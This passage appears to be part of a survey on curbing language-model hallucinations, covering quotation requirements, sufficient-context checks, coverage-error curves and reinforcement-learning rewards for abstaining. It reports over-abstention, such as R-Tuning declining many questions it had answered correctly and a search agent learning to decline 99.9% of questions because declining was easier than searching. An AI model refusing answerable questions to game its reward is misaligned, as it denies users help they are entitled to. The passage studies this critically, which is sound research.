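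A larger model can often reject a false claim if it also has the evidence against it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which are models that search for evidence over many steps. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 of its tasks when it received every relevant record, and 91 when it also received a false summary. The baseline that had to retrieve the records scored only 12 out of 100. The test measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have declined if given the option.

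Stating the penalty for errors and adding sample answers to the prompt had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

### Requiring a quotation for each claim

The instructions can also require the model to quote, word for word, the source text that supports each claim. A program can then search the source for each quotation and reject any that are invented.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tried this with 14 models and 222 generated questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They supplied relevant sections of the guidelines and told the models to follow each clinical claim with a short exact quotation. A program checked the wording, and a judge model decided whether the quotations alone supported the whole sentence. These are the results for seven of the models:

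| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Share of those that the quotation fully supports | Share of all claims with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 36.2% | 13.2% |

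Among claims with an exact quotation, the share fully supported by the quotation ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across the 14 models. Complete failures, where the quotation gave no support or contradicted the claim, made up less than 2% for 11 of the models but between 8% and 17% for three small ones. With a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, full support ranged from 24.0% to 65.9%, and complete failures were more common.

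Usually the quotation supported only part of the claim. Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin, not the timing. The model seldom invented such details. When a judge searched the sections the model had received, it found support for another 316 of Opus 5's 658 claims, raising the supported share from 37% to 85%. Opus 5 therefore scored low mostly because it chose its quotations poorly.

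A developer who deleted every claim that its quotation does not fully support would lose 414 of Opus 5's claims, including the 316 with support elsewhere in the guidelines. A better first step is to change the instruction. When the researchers asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", the share of all claims that were fully supported by their quotations rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Opus 5's share rose from 37% to 54% and GPT-5.4's from 76% to 88%, while quotations became about a quarter longer. GPT-4.1 mini produced fewer exact quotations, and its share fell from 13% to 8%.

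The study had no version without quotations, so it can't show whether requiring them makes models add less, but it does show that quotations make additions easier to find. If the library's chatbot had to support its claim about birth certificates with a quotation from the leaflet, it might drop the claim, or it might make up a line, which the program would catch. It could also quote the line about the guardian's signature, and only a judge or an attentive parent would notice that this line doesn't mention a certificate. The study also didn't test abstention, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed every question to have an answer in the guidelines.

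### Supplying sufficient text

Whoever runs a chatbot also decides which text it receives. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. For example, a text stating that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for determining which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

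A program can apply this test before the chatbot replies, since the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But a text that gives a wrong answer also counts as sufficient, so the test would pass Setiawan's altered passages.

A yes-or-no label also works badly for questions with several parts. The leaflet doesn't mention e-books, so it is insufficient for the parent's whole question, but a chatbot that declined for that reason would withhold four useful facts. The system should split such a question and test each part separately.

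Supplying documents can make a model decline less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of the drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information. The researchers suggest that having any text may increase a model's confidence. Developers have since replaced all three models.

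These results seem to conflict with Setiawan's, in which small models almost always abstained when the evidence was missing. One likely reason is that Setiawan removed every passage needed for the answer, while the insufficient text in the earlier study often contained part of the answer. In one case, the documents listed a film's actresses but not the television role that the question asked about. A model can complete a partial answer from memory or by guessing. Setiawan also gave the models an explicit option to abstain, which may have helped, and neither study separates the two explanations.

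Accurate text can also lead to wrong answers. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes search agents that answer a question with accurate evidence about a similar but different one. For example, a chatbot might quote a library page's e-book limit for adults exactly but present it as the limit for children. A library with one short leaflet therefore has little reason to give the chatbot other pages about borrowing as well.

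Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient, so a system that always abstained in such cases would lose those correct answers. Some came from memory, and others were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Losing them would make a general assistant less useful. Always abstaining makes more sense for a library's own chatbot, where these answers would be unsupported.

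### Error against share answered

Developers building a system around a model can let it answer and then withhold the doubtful answers. Any such filter reduces the number of wrong answers, but so would discarding answers at random.

Suppose that chatbot A answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If the system discards half of its answers at random, about 10 wrong ones will remain. The share of questions with a wrong answer has halved, but an answer that reaches the user is as likely to be wrong as before. Now suppose that A also gives each answer a confidence score, and the system keeps only the most confident ones:

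| Answers kept | Wrong, keeping the most confident | Wrong, keeping a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 80 | 8 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| 50 | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) |

An evaluator can plot the percentage of answers that are wrong against the share of questions answered, which researchers call coverage. The line is flat if the system chooses which questions to answer at random, but if it chooses them by informative confidence scores, the error falls as it answers fewer questions.

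Evaluators can also use the curve to compare chatbots that decline at different rates. Suppose chatbot B answers only 50 of the questions and gets five wrong. Its error rate is 10%, half of A's, but only because it answers fewer questions. A could reach the same 10% while answering 80 questions, and it would get only 4% wrong if it answered 50.

Joren and colleagues used such curves to test whether sufficiency labels help. They trained a simple formula to predict wrong answers from the model's confidence and the label. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, using both made its answers over 5% more accurate than using confidence alone. For Google's Gemma, the label made no difference on a harder set, where the model got 18.4% right overall.

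Setiawan tried a different filter, in which the model answers a second time without the passages and the system abstains if the two answers conflict. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%. But with supportive text, it also withheld 49.8% of the answers that the models had previously got right. Another version used a small program to check for contradictions between the passages and the second answer. It answered 14.0% of the misleading questions and withheld 31.0% of the correct answers.

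With either filter, the average error along the curve rose slightly, from 0.434 to about 0.45. The models' memory was a poor guide, since without passages they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading test. Setiawan presents both filters as diagnostic tools that are not ready for use. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on leading models removed far more wrong answers than correct ones.

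### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to decline. The model writes several responses to each training question, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, have the model give an answer and then mark it "sure" or "unsure". They count "unsure" as abstaining. For each question, the model writes ten responses, and a second program groups those that mean the same. The reward for a response in the correct format is:

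reward = 2 × format + confidence + 4 × accuracy

Format, accuracy and confidence each score 1 or 0. Format scores 1 if the response has the required layout, and accuracy scores 1 if the answer is right. Confidence scores 1 if the model has high confidence in an answer that at least five of the ten responses share, or low confidence in one that fewer share.

Suppose that the question is when a library opened, and the right answer is 1962. Six responses give 1962, three give 1965 and one gives 1971:

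| Response | Format | Confidence | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, sure | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 1962, unsure | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1965, unsure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1965, sure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A confident correct answer earns the most, and doubting a wrong answer earns more than insisting on it. But the method rewards confidence in mistakes that the model makes consistently. If six responses had given 1965, "1965, sure" would have earned 3 and "1965, unsure" only 2. The method also needs the accuracy reward, because the model abstained on almost every question when the researchers set that reward's weight to zero.

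They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one collection of questions and tested them on three unfamiliar ones. A combined score measured how well the models answered what they had known and abstained on the rest. The trained models scored 61 to 81 out of 100, while prompts that invited abstention never scored above 60. But the share of questions answered correctly fell in every unfamiliar test, by 0.4 to 15.4 points. The largest drop was Llama's on Natural Questions, from 37.1% to 21.7%. Responses also took three to four times as long, because the model writes out an answer even when it abstains.

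*TruthRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the error penalty with L set to 1. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how this reward can fail. Suppose a question is too hard for the model, and nine of ten responses are wrong while one abstains. The average reward is −0.9, so the abstention is above average and training makes it more likely. A small model gets many such questions wrong early in training and may learn to abstain on everything before it learns to answer.

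KARL changes the reward according to whether any response to the question is correct:

| Response | Reward if at least one response is correct | Reward if none is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Does not occur |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

In the first stage, part of the training uses a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to answer what it can. The second stage uses only the rewards in the table, which do little to discourage guessing. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, ten responses have a 65% chance of including a correct one. When they do, training treats abstaining as no better than a wrong answer. That may be acceptable for trivia, but not for questions about visas.

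Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions by several methods. The table compares the results there and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that was not part of the training. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

| Training | Natural Questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
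| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers on Natural Questions by 38.6 percentage points and raised correct ones by 4. But training that rewarded only correctness would have raised correct answers to 56.3%. KARL has 13.6 points fewer correct answers than that version and 27 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.5 times the credit for a correct one. By the same calculation, TruthRL is better than KARL once the penalty exceeds 1.5 times that credit.

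R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it seemed unsure of, can make the model decline many questions it could have answered. On the science questions, its result is the best in the table by error rate alone, with wrong answers falling from 18.0% to 1.9%, but correct answers also fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Out of every 100 questions, the model declined at least 69 that it had answered correctly before training.

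Other researchers adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead set it separately for each question. They trained a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and this starting reward for abstaining:

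abstention reward = 1 − *p*^γ

Here *p* is the model's earlier success rate on the question, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the researchers call courage, although a lower value encourages more answers. If *p* is 40% and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.60, while answering earns 0.40 on average. If γ is 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.17, so the model does better to answer. During training, the researchers then raise the reward for abstaining if the model abstains less often than expected, and lower it if the model abstains more often.

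With γ at 0.2, wrong answers fell from 43.6% of all questions to 27.9%, and correct ones from 55.2% to 52.9%. That is a small loss for a large reduction in errors. The researchers also claim that their method escapes the trade-off imposed by a fixed abstention reward, but plotting error against share answered suggests a smaller advantage:

| Abstention reward | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
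|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 98.8% | 44.1% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.2 | 80.8% | 33.8% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.25 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 76.1% | 35.1% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.5 | 69.4% | 30.1% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 66.2% | 29.2% |

When the two methods answer similar shares of questions, their results differ by roughly one to three points. The method with a separate reward for each question has a clearer advantage in stability. The agents in this comparison had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model. Without that preparation, a fixed abstention reward of just 0.05 made the agent decline 99.9% of questions, probably because declining is much easier than searching. Separate rewards for each question prevented this.

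None of these training experiments used a leading model. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate shows that a leading model can decline most of the obscure questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it doesn't show how Google achieved this or how many correct answers the model lost by declining.
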